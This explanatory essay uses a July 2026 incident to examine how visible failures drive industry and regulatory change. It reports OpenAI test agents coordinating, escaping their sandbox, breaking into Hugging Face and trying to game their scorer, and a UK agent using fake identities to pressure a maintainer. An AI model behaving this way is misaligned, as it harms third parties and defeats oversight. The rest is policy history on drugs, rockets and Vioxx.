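# How one visible AI failure can reshape a whole industry and its regulation

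## The July 2026 AI break-in and the older failures it is compared with

In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, often over many steps. No human directed the attack, and OpenAI did not know about it for about a week. The break-in was a visible failure, meaning a single, datable failure that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Such a failure at one company can change what its rivals do, what governments require and what the public believes about the whole industry. Drug makers and rocket companies have long experience of these effects, far more than the makers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The break-in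 has left an unusually full public record.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it broke into a practice target. The agents worked inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it explained that the agents ran without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the most the models could do.

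The test was very hard, and parts of it may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Separate OpenAI agents, each stuck on its own task, used a shared software store inside the company's research network as an improvised message board, though OpenAI had not meant them to communicate. They also got out onto the open internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service. OpenAI later found that agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.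 An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that same month, accounted for roughly 5 percent.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) recounts that the company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort real threats from noise, connected the early signals but did not rate the alert as critical or page the on-call team. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement and could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but not whose system it was.

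The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert went off over what looked like a separate matter. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its intrusion, and the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

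The remaining details came out gradually. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know when OpenAI had realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI gave the date in a technical report on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) picked out as one of the report's main findings that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing its models were responsible.

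### What METR found

Outside researchers published their own account the same day. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gave no such count, but the company told reporters that METR's figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

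METR also gave a different explanation for the attack. In July OpenAI had said the agents were after the answers to the test, but METR found that within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags themselves. Most of their later effort went into the automated scorer. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

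The number of agents involved is better established than their motives. The counts come from a near-complete copy of the message board, and OpenAI has confirmed the main one. The evidence about motives comes from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. These were so long that the three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, used AI agents for much of the reading, though METR itself calls those agents "often-unreliable". Lemieux and Abouzeid, who compared the published accounts, treat it as settled that OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in, but treat their reasons as disputed.

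OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had reached, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A regulator would probably ask these questions first, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts for the answers.

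### From one failure to the next

After a visible failure, rivals and customers react, and companies may pause, voluntarily or under orders. Governments can respond with inquiries, bills or lawsuits. Public trust may change, perhaps only in the company that failed or perhaps in the whole industry. Other companies see how that company fared, which affects what they will admit when something of their own goes wrong.

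The early effects appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. Supporters of open models took this as proof of their case. Within a week, many of the largest technology companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and dozens of firms led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, did not join the alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban but called for the government to test every model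 above a certain level of capability before release.

Perrigo reads the industry's moves as an attempt to head off a crackdown on open models. If that is right, the companies were responding to the prospect of a law, and an industry can change in response to a failure before regulation does.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into real companies' systems during tests in which they had internet access by mistake, according to SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's admission made Anthropic's easier, or at least harder to put off. OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed some training of its most advanced models.

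The last link, from the reaction to one failure to candour about the next, is the hardest to observe because failures that companies keep secret leave no public trace. METR's report, the main independent account of the July 2026 break-in, contains a small piece of direct evidence. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they knew while working that they might be giving AI companies a reason not to invite outsiders in after the next serious incident. They added that this had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but that they stood by their conclusions.

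Weeks before its report came out, METR proposed a routine that would depend less on goodwill. Companies would log every incident of this kind and open the worst ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. By then, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Who can stop a drug, a rocket or an AI test

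The drug and rocket industries are useful comparisons because both have had many visible failures, and in both an outside agency helps decide what happens afterward.

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first test it in the laboratory and on animals, and then in people. The human trials run in three phases with growing numbers of subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. Physicians, statisticians and chemists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then review the company's results. The agency does not normally test drugs itself. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, it generally expects two well-designed trials, in case the first result came from chance or bias. It approves the drug if the benefits outweigh the known risks for the patients who will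 take it.

Drugs are still monitored after approval because no trial can reveal everything about their safety. A company that learns of a side effect that is both serious and unexpected must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* sets out several ways to take a drug off the market if the evidence turns against it. The FDA can propose to withdraw its approval and offer the company a hearing. If the danger is imminent, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. The FDA can also tell the company that the problem is serious enough to justify removing the drug and ask it to give up the hearing and withdraw the product voluntarily, so a withdrawal described as voluntary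 may have been requested by the FDA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of commercial rocket after a mishap, halting its flights until someone has dealt with the cause, even if nobody was hurt. Failing to complete a launch or re-entry as planned can be enough. In May 2026 the FAA required an investigation before SpaceX could launch its Starship rocket again, although the agency had no reports of injury to the public or damage to public property, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*.

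The grounding can end when the FAA accepts the final investigation report, including any corrective actions, or earlier if the FAA decides that the problem does not endanger the public. The FAA made that earlier decision in March 2025, according to Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut*, letting Starship fly before SpaceX had finished investigating a failure that January. The FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* makes public safety the test in both cases.

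With frontier AI, the developer itself usually designs the test, runs it, keeps the logs and decides when to stop.

| | Runs the tests | Clears the product or launch | Can order a halt | Investigates a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company | FDA | FDA, or the health secretary in an emergency | The company reports, the FDA reviews |
| Commercial rockets | The operator | FAA | FAA | Usually the operator, under FAA oversight |
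| Frontier AI | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, with any outsiders it invites |

In the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI alone decided to carry on after each warning sign. In late May, a team inside the company saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the software store they were using. OpenAI took the store offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's technical report mentions no outside body that had to agree to the restart.

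Drug companies also run their own trials, and rocket companies mostly investigate their own accidents. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FAA had let the operator lead the investigation of every mishap for which the agency had lead authority. But someone outside the company must be satisfied before drug trials or rocket launches can resume, and the OpenAI tests had no such requirement. Even an outside reviewer might not have been enough in July. OpenAI has said that the leaders who handled the outage did not understand that the agents had built a message board or what it meant, so a reviewer who relied on those leaders for information could easily have missed it too.

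### Near misses and slow harm

The break-in counts as a visible failure because, unlike much other harm, it has known dates, a named victim and a company that publicly accepted responsibility.

Some harm accumulates slowly. The FDA's *Step 5*, its guidance on monitoring drugs after approval, describes how the picture of a product's safety changes over the months and years it is on sale. The painkiller Vioxx was on the market for five years before its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 over heart attacks and strokes. A withdrawal can become the visible failure that everyone remembers, because it happens on a single date while the harm is spread over years.

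A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. One happened later in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber evaluation with internet access switched on. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that an agent invented several identities and used them to press the volunteer maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. If the maintainer had agreed, the same conduct might have put malicious code into other people's software.

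Outsiders usually learn of a near miss only if someone chooses to tell them. The unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May was a near miss, and the public heard about it, in August, only because a much worse event had followed. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly warn that their collection of 18 AI incidents from 2026 contains only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how often AI agents do such things.

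## Why a few failures change an industry and most do not

Most failures, including deadly ones, change little outside the company where they happened. Political scientists who study the exceptions use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that pushes an issue onto the policy agenda, the short list of problems officials are seriously trying to deal with. John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book but applied it to anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, defined it precisely enough for researchers to measure.

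### What a focusing event needs

Birkland defines a potential focusing event by five conditions, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper he co-wrote. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal that harm could come later. The harm must fall, or threaten to fall, on a particular place or a community with a shared interest, which gives somebody a reason to demand action. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time, which leaves officials little chance to deal with it quietly first. Birkland calls the event "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will attract.

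These conditions exclude some very large crises. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not qualify, because it unfolded slowly, experts had expected a pandemic and the harm was not limited to one area. Other researchers use different criteria, and *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a prime example.

The July 2026 break-in fits the definition reasonably well. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July was sudden, and most officials probably heard about it when everyone else did. It is less clear that the event was rare, since Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models nine days later and METR soon documented dozens of other incidents. The damage was modest, so the event qualifies mainly because it suggested that harm might come later.

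In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people judge an accident partly by its signal value, meaning what it suggests about the future. A train crash that kills many people may disturb few people beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains and think they know how often crashes happen. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths.

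Attention alone rarely produces a law, however. Kingdon's explanation built on the idea that problems and solutions often exist independently of each other and combine unpredictably. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces that idea to 1972. Kingdon described three streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and politics (who is in power, what interest groups want and what officials believe the public wants). When the three come together, a policy window opens, and people who have been promoting a solution, sometimes for years, can attach it to a current problem. The window usually closes soon, when the press and public lose interest.

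The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings in the United States attract as much attention but seldom lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on very divisive issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to leave less room for the other's. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) describes how natural disasters and industrial accidents also mobilized groups that tried to widen an issue and groups that tried to contain it.

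DeLeo and colleagues also cite research by Kristin O'Donovan, which found that single events tend not to open policy windows. In that account, windows open as officials accumulate experience of the same problem, so a famous disaster may owe some of its influence to earlier, less famous ones. A new law also doesn't prove that anyone has learned much, since many laws passed after disasters mostly send more money to existing institutions.

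### One poison, different results

Diethylene glycol is a sweet-tasting industrial solvent, used in antifreeze, that destroys the kidneys. It has got into medicines many times since the 1930s. The poison is the same each time, so differences in how governments responded must have other causes.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Ballentine (1981) told the story in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article for the FDA's magazine. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and in September the company began sending out 633 shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide. On 11 October the American Medical Association received reports of deaths from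 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The association identified the poison in its laboratory and issued warnings through newspapers and radio.

The FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children.

Selling an untested and poisonous medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", Ballentine wrote, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, publicly complained that the agency had to act on a "technical and trivial charge" and said the only remedy was a law requiring medicines to be safe.

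Such a law was already before Congress. A bill to replace the 1906 food and drug act had made little headway for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*, a history of the agency's powers. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first warnings. The public outcry had also changed the bill, which now required makers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 another drug disaster, thalidomide, helped another pending bill through Congress.

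Earlier harm had not been enough to pass the 1938 law. Campbell reminded the public of dinitrophenol, a drug that had been killing and blinding people for years. The FDA had assembled an exhibition of dangerous or useless products that were legal to sell, including a radium tonic called Radithor. Those injuries were scattered and gradual, whereas the elixir deaths occurred within a few weeks and had a single cause. This contrast, within one country and one decade, is good evidence for Birkland's emphasis on suddenness. It is weaker evidence that the poisoning caused the law. Ballentine acknowledged that most of the arguments over the bill had been resolved by 1937, so some version might have passed anyway. The poisoning more clearly sped up the bill and added the requirement to prove safety.

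*Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*, a study of the Gambian poisoning, counts at least 15 major outbreaks of diethylene glycol poisoning on six continents since 1937, with thousands of deaths. The outbreak in Panama became public in October 2006. A laboratory run by the state's Social Security Fund had made cough syrup with diethylene glycol mislabelled as glycerin, a harmless syrup. Bogdanich and Hooker, who investigated the trade for the *New York Times*, reported that counterfeiters profit from this substitution and that Panamanian officials had unwittingly mixed the poison into 260,000 bottles of medicine. Contaminated syrup had been in circulation since 2004, according to the Defensoría del Pueblo, Panama's ombudsman, but the authorities at first took the illness for an unusual disease. Newsroom Panama's *10 years after worst health scandal, court slaps wrists*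 puts the deaths at well over 100, and the Panama News' *Linda Thomas's sentence voided, but not René Luciani's* puts them at more than 400.

Much of what followed in Panama happened in the courts. In 2016 judges sentenced one person to five years in prison and four others to 12 months, and acquitted six, Newsroom Panama reported. The laboratory closed. Compensation took far longer. In April 2026 Panama's judiciary posted a document about one victim's claim for six million balboas, or US$6 million (Órgano Judicial, 2026).

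The Panamanian deaths also led to a small change in the United States. In May 2007 the FDA issued *Testing of Glycerin for Diethylene Glycol* (2007), guidance on how drug makers should check for the poison. Covington's *FDA Implements Guidance on Testing of High-Risk Drug Components for Diethylene Glycol* (2023) describes a replacement, issued after further poisonings abroad, that covers more ingredients and took effect immediately. Neither was a new law, and the FDA states that the later guidance is not binding. American regulators already had the powers their predecessors lacked in 1937, so a new failure had less to change.

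At least 66 children died in The Gambia in 2022. The syrups suspected of causing the deaths had entered the country on 21 June, according to *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*. Tests later found the poison in four products from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company. On 4 October the health ministry suspended all imports from the company, and the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a worldwide alert the next day.

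The Gambia could turn medicines away at its border but had no power over a factory in India. India's health minister denied that the syrups were contaminated, Michigan Public (2023) reported, although the WHO's laboratory analysis had confirmed the contamination. India maintained that its own control samples were clean, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Gambia Mandates Pre-shipment Quality Testing for All Medicines Exported from India*.

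Even so, from 1 June 2023 India required every cough syrup exporter to obtain a certificate from a designated laboratory (Taylor, 2023, *Asia-Pacific Roundup*). The Gambia imposed its own tests on medicines before shipment, but an official there said the rule applied "to India for now only" (Reuters, 2023, *Gambia tightens rules for Indian drugs after cough syrup deaths*).

India's testing rule covered exports, and children in India later died from syrup containing the same poison. DW noted that 12 children had died in Jammu, in northern India, in 2019 and 2020, before the Gambian deaths. In June 2026 India ended an exemption that had let shops in villages of fewer than 1,000 people sell cough syrup without meeting some licensing rules, according to *Govt tightens sale of cough syrups* (Singh, 2026). That change governs who may sell the syrup, but in the Gambian and Panamanian cases the poison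 was in the bottle before any seller or patient received it.

The death toll does not explain these different results, because Panama lost at least about as many people from a far smaller population. The 1937 failure exposed a gap in the law, and the legislature that could close it answered to the people who had suffered. Chemists had quickly identified the poison, and a bill was already pending. In Panama, a mislabelled ingredient had passed through a chain of suppliers to the state's own laboratory, so the government was both the regulator and one of the parties at fault. In the Gambian case, the manufacturer operated in another country, whose government denied the link. The three cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most.

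### When several governments must agree

Harm that crosses borders can speed up a response. After the April 1986 explosion at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl nuclear plant spread radioactive material across Europe, governments agreed on two treaties within five months, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employed reactor experts and people who could draft treaties, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the fallout could be traced to one reactor. Japan's Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear events but led only to a non-binding action plan.

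Much of the work to protect the ozone layer also came before the discovery of the ozone hole. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiation. DuPont, a leading manufacturer and a powerful opponent of regulation, had substitutes it could sell and came to support a phase-out. Governments agreed to phase out the gases when they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By contrast, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty after COVID-19, amid disputes over the origin of the virus, and the United States stayed out.

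These cases suggest that an international agreement is most likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a trusted institution exists, a remedy is ready and the main powers see some advantage in signing. This list is a rough guide because it is based on a handful of well-known cases. An AI failure could easily lack several of these conditions. No international body has both the technical knowledge of frontier AI and the standing that the atomic agency had in 1986. The culprit in the July 2026 break-in was clear within days of its discovery, but the known damage fell mainly on one company, and no government had to demand an explanation from another.

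### The argument over AI warning shots

People who worry about AI usually call a limited failure a "warning shot" if it makes others take a larger future danger seriously, but they disagree on what counts. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects several definitions. One reserves the term for a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. A looser term, "warning sign", covers any event that raises such concern, whatever damage it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used "fire alarm" in 2017 for something that makes everyone know that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable. A definition based on behaviour would count an event only if it made several AI labs change course, regardless of the damage.

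The July 2026 break-in was nowhere near a global catastrophe, so it does not meet the definition that requires one. It easily counts as a warning sign. Whether it passes the behavioural test depends on what OpenAI's rivals did differently and why, which nobody could have known on the day of the announcement.

One objection to the idea of warning shots is that it is circular. If a warning shot is an event that convinces people of a danger, then predicting that a warning shot will convince people predicts nothing. By definition, the worst has not happened, so people who doubt the danger can take the mild outcome as proof that they are right. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny, and it was easy to see the behaviour as a bug to patch.

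Birkland's word "potential" avoids much of this difficulty, because a researcher can first describe an event by features such as its suddenness and then check separately whether it changed anything. The objection still holds against people who expect a warning shot to persuade others without further argument.

Another objection is that people will explain the event away. Suppose an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment lets patients die because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and their lawyers look for explanations that protect the hospitals. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or accepted another explanation.

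People may also draw a conclusion that has little to do with the event. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified organisms in the late 1990s, though it rates the relevance of both as low. Conversely, it found that the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19 had led to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research but no significant change in policy.

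Many who accept this objection conclude that campaigners should explain the danger and draft the remedy before a failure happens. The 1938 law is evidence for this view, since the FDA had spent years doing both. Others reply that political effect is the wrong measure. They argue that a real failure is useful even if no politician notices, because it gives engineers details they could not have invented, much as a plane crash does for air accident investigators.

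The break-in partly supports each side. OpenAI accepted responsibility, which removed the most obvious way to explain the event away. But Perrigo reported that supporters of open-weight models quickly took the break-in as proof of their case. The agents' motives are also still in dispute.

Some researchers doubt that there will be a survivable warning. A sufficiently capable AI system might do nothing alarming until nobody could stop it, and people might not survive its first unmistakable failure. The usual reply is that weaker systems will try similar things first and fail publicly. The July 2026 break-in shows that some dangerous behaviour appears while it is still survivable, but it doesn't show that all dangerous behaviour will.

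Another reply is that governments may not need a disaster to act. They recognised the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and an AI system that could kill everyone would threaten politicians as well as the public. This is a fair point about motivation, but it assumes that leaders will find an abstract prediction as convincing as a vivid event. Even governments that take a danger seriously may not agree on a response. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament but never agreed on how to achieve it.

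### The failures that changed nothing

Both sides of this debate rely on a small set of famous cases, many of which are famous because they had large effects. Most of the examples that AI Impacts lists end with a law, a treaty, a ban or a turn in public opinion, so an estimate of the power of disasters based on such a list would be far too high. The later outbreaks make it hard to argue from the 1937 poisoning alone that about a hundred deaths from a contaminated medicine will produce a landmark law within a year.

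A better estimate would have to include all the failures that could have changed something, even those that did not. For AI, the closest available list is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents in the database by 13 October 2025, with 5,300 reports about them. There is no tally of how many led to a new law or a lasting change in company practice. Even if 60 had, that would be only one in 20.

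Even that rate could be too high for AI failures in general. The database relies on media reports, so it misses many minor events and overrepresents prominent ones, which are the most likely to have an effect. But it also includes many events that could never have become focusing events. Some were of a kind that happens regularly, such as frauds that use faked video or audio. Others became known slowly. Birkland's definition requires the public and policymakers to learn of an event almost simultaneously, but the average delay in reporting was 170 days among the 75 self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues examined. The most useful denominator would include only sudden, rare failures that the public and policymakers discovered together, whether or not those failures had any effect.

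Some of the other failures may still have had influence. If policy windows open because experience accumulates, as O'Donovan found, an incident that changes nothing by itself may strengthen the case for action after the next one. Dinitrophenol's victims had not been enough to get the drug bill through Congress, but Campbell cited them when he argued for the law that passed in 1938.

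## When a failure hurts rival companies and when it helps them

When one company fails, its rivals face two opposite effects. Spillover is the harm the failure does to rivals, for instance when their customers begin to doubt the whole type of product. Competitive gain is the customers or investment that rivals win as a result. The two usually happen together, and sales figures show only the difference between them. A rival whose sales stay level may have lost many frightened customers and gained just as many from the company that failed.

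### A worked example

Suppose a failed product loses L = 100 customers. A share s = 0.6 of them moves to rival products, and the other 40 people stop using this kind of product. The rivals already have N = 400 customers of their own. They lose a share q of those customers, who conclude that the rival products are dangerous too. The rivals' net change is:

sL − qN = 60 − 400q

If 5 percent of the rivals' own customers leave, the rivals lose 20 customers and gain 60, for a net gain of 40. If 25 percent leave, they lose 100 and still gain 60, for a net loss of 40. They come out ahead as long as fewer than 15 percent leave.

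The value of q depends largely on what people believe caused the failure. Other companies' customers have little reason to leave if one factory contaminated a batch of pills, but much more reason if the danger comes from how a whole class of drugs works in the body. Believing that the danger is shared also lowers s, because people who leave one product will avoid others that seem dangerous in the same way. If s fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the rivals would be worse off once q passed 0.075.

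The size of the failed product also matters, because a small company's failure can frighten away many more customers than it frees up for rivals to win. If the product had only 10 customers to lose and its rivals had 490, the rivals would break even at a q of about 0.012.

The example leaves out people who have not yet bought anything. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2005) uses a similar calculation that also counts people who would have started using a rival drug but now will not. If 20 such people stayed away in the example, the break-even point would fall from 0.15 to 0.10. These losses matter most in a young market, where much of a company's future business comes from people who are not yet customers.

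### Vioxx and its competitors

Vioxx belonged to a class of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. They relieved pain no better than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, but they were easier on the stomach. Pfizer sold the only two others on the American market. Celebrex came out shortly before Vioxx in 1999, and Bextra followed in 2002.

In 2003 Vioxx brought Merck $2.5 billion in sales. Merck was also testing whether the drug could stop colon polyps from coming back. *Product Liability Litigation* (Rotthoff, 2007) describes the trial, which enrolled 2,600 patients and compared 25 milligrams of Vioxx with a placebo over three years. After 18 months of treatment, the patients on Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than those on the placebo, and an outside panel recommended ending the trial early.

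Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. According to PBS NewsHour's *Merck Pulls Pain Medication Vioxx From Market* (2004), the company believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new warning, but withdrew it because patients had other treatments. An earlier trial had pointed to heart problems, and Merck's handling of those data later counted against it in court.

Merck's shares fell from $45.07 to $33.00 that day, which cut the company's value by $26.8 billion, or 27 percent. Much of this was lost income, since Vioxx had about nine years of patent protection left. The rest reflected the cost of the recall, the lawsuits investors expected and the damage to Merck's reputation.

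Rotthoff also ran an event study on the shares of 14 other large drug companies, comparing each share's movement around the news with the movement its usual relationship to the wider market would predict. Pfizer stood to gain the most, but its shares rose only 1.4 percent. Together, the 14 companies lost about $2.8 billion in value. None of their movements was large enough to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. Rotthoff's explanation is that two pressures worked against each other, because competitors could expect to pick up Vioxx's customers but their own COX-2 drugs might have the same fault.

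By early 2005, Merck and Pfizer stood to gain or lose together. In February, a panel of FDA advisers voted on whether the companies should be free to sell three drugs. The vote was 31 to 1 in favour of Pfizer's Celebrex, but only 17 to 13 for Pfizer's Bextra and 17 to 15 for Merck's Vioxx. Merck's shares rose 13 percent that day and Pfizer's rose 6.9 percent. The possible return of Vioxx meant more competition for Pfizer, but the panel's support for Pfizer's own drugs evidently mattered more to investors.

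The relief lasted only until 7 April 2005, when Pfizer withdrew Bextra at the FDA's request. The agency also called for a "black box" warning, its most serious kind, on Celebrex, and for stronger warnings on most of the older anti-inflammatory drugs.

### Where the patients went

*Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes* (Collins, Simon and Tennyson, 2013) measured what patients did between the two withdrawals. It used quarterly totals of prescriptions paid for by Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, in 48 states and Washington, DC, from 2001 to 2005. It compared prescriptions before and after the Vioxx withdrawal, allowing for existing trends and for differences between the states' patients and drug policies.

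Prescriptions for Bextra fell by 52 percent, while those for Celebrex rose by about 16 percent. Both drugs belonged to the same class and came from Pfizer, so neither the class nor the maker can explain the difference. One possible reason is that doctors saw Celebrex as safer after David Graham, an FDA researcher, reported in August 2004 that heart risks were higher with Vioxx than with Celebrex. Pfizer also immediately launched marketing campaigns to attract Vioxx users to Celebrex, according to Zhang's 2006 doctoral dissertation, *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure*.

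After the April 2005 warning, Celebrex's Medicaid prescriptions fell by about 19 percent, which wiped out the earlier increase. Spillover can hurt companies for a fault they do not have, but in this case it led patients to give up Bextra months before its withdrawal, and the FDA eventually judged that their worry was justified.

Prescriptions for drugs outside the class rose after the Vioxx withdrawal, by nearly 9 percent for the older anti-inflammatory drugs and by 16 percent for simple painkillers, which do not reduce inflammation. Customers switched to products that seemed different enough from Vioxx not to share its danger.

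Collins and colleagues also tracked individual patients through a national survey that follows people for two years. Of 206 people who took Vioxx in 2004, only 12.5 percent used any COX-2 drug in 2005, while about 30 percent used an older anti-inflammatory drug. Many seem to have stopped treatment. Adding up use across all four drug groups, the researchers put continued use at under 53 percent, compared with 66 percent in 2003 among people who had taken Vioxx in 2002. The drop was steeper among patients over 65, from 82 percent to 52 percent.

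The survey reports use by year, so it cannot separate the effect of the Vioxx withdrawal from that of the events of April 2005. It does suggest that s was low for the remaining COX-2 drugs. Among adults who had not used a COX-2 drug the year before, the share who started one also fell, from 3.5 percent in 2003 to 0.5 percent in 2005.

Vioxx was an extreme case. It was the largest drug withdrawal in history at the time, with congressional hearings and worldwide press coverage. Collins and colleagues warn that less famous withdrawals may have different effects.

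### Fen-phen and other withdrawals

Fen-phen was a popular weight-loss treatment that combined the drug phentermine with either Pondimin or Redux. In September 1997, Wyeth withdrew Pondimin and Redux at the FDA's request because they could cause fatal heart valve disease. Six million Americans had used them. Phentermine and several other diet drugs stayed on the market.

Cawley and Rizzo studied what happened to those remaining drugs, and to the competitors of five other drugs that companies withdrew between 1997 and 2001. They used the same national survey that Collins and colleagues later used, with 124,314 yearly observations of adults from 1996 to 2002. For each class, they compared the odds that a person used one of the remaining drugs before and after the withdrawal. The odds are the chance of using a drug divided by the chance of not using it. They adjusted for factors including age,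 income, insurance, whether the person had the condition the drugs treat, and the general growth in prescriptions.

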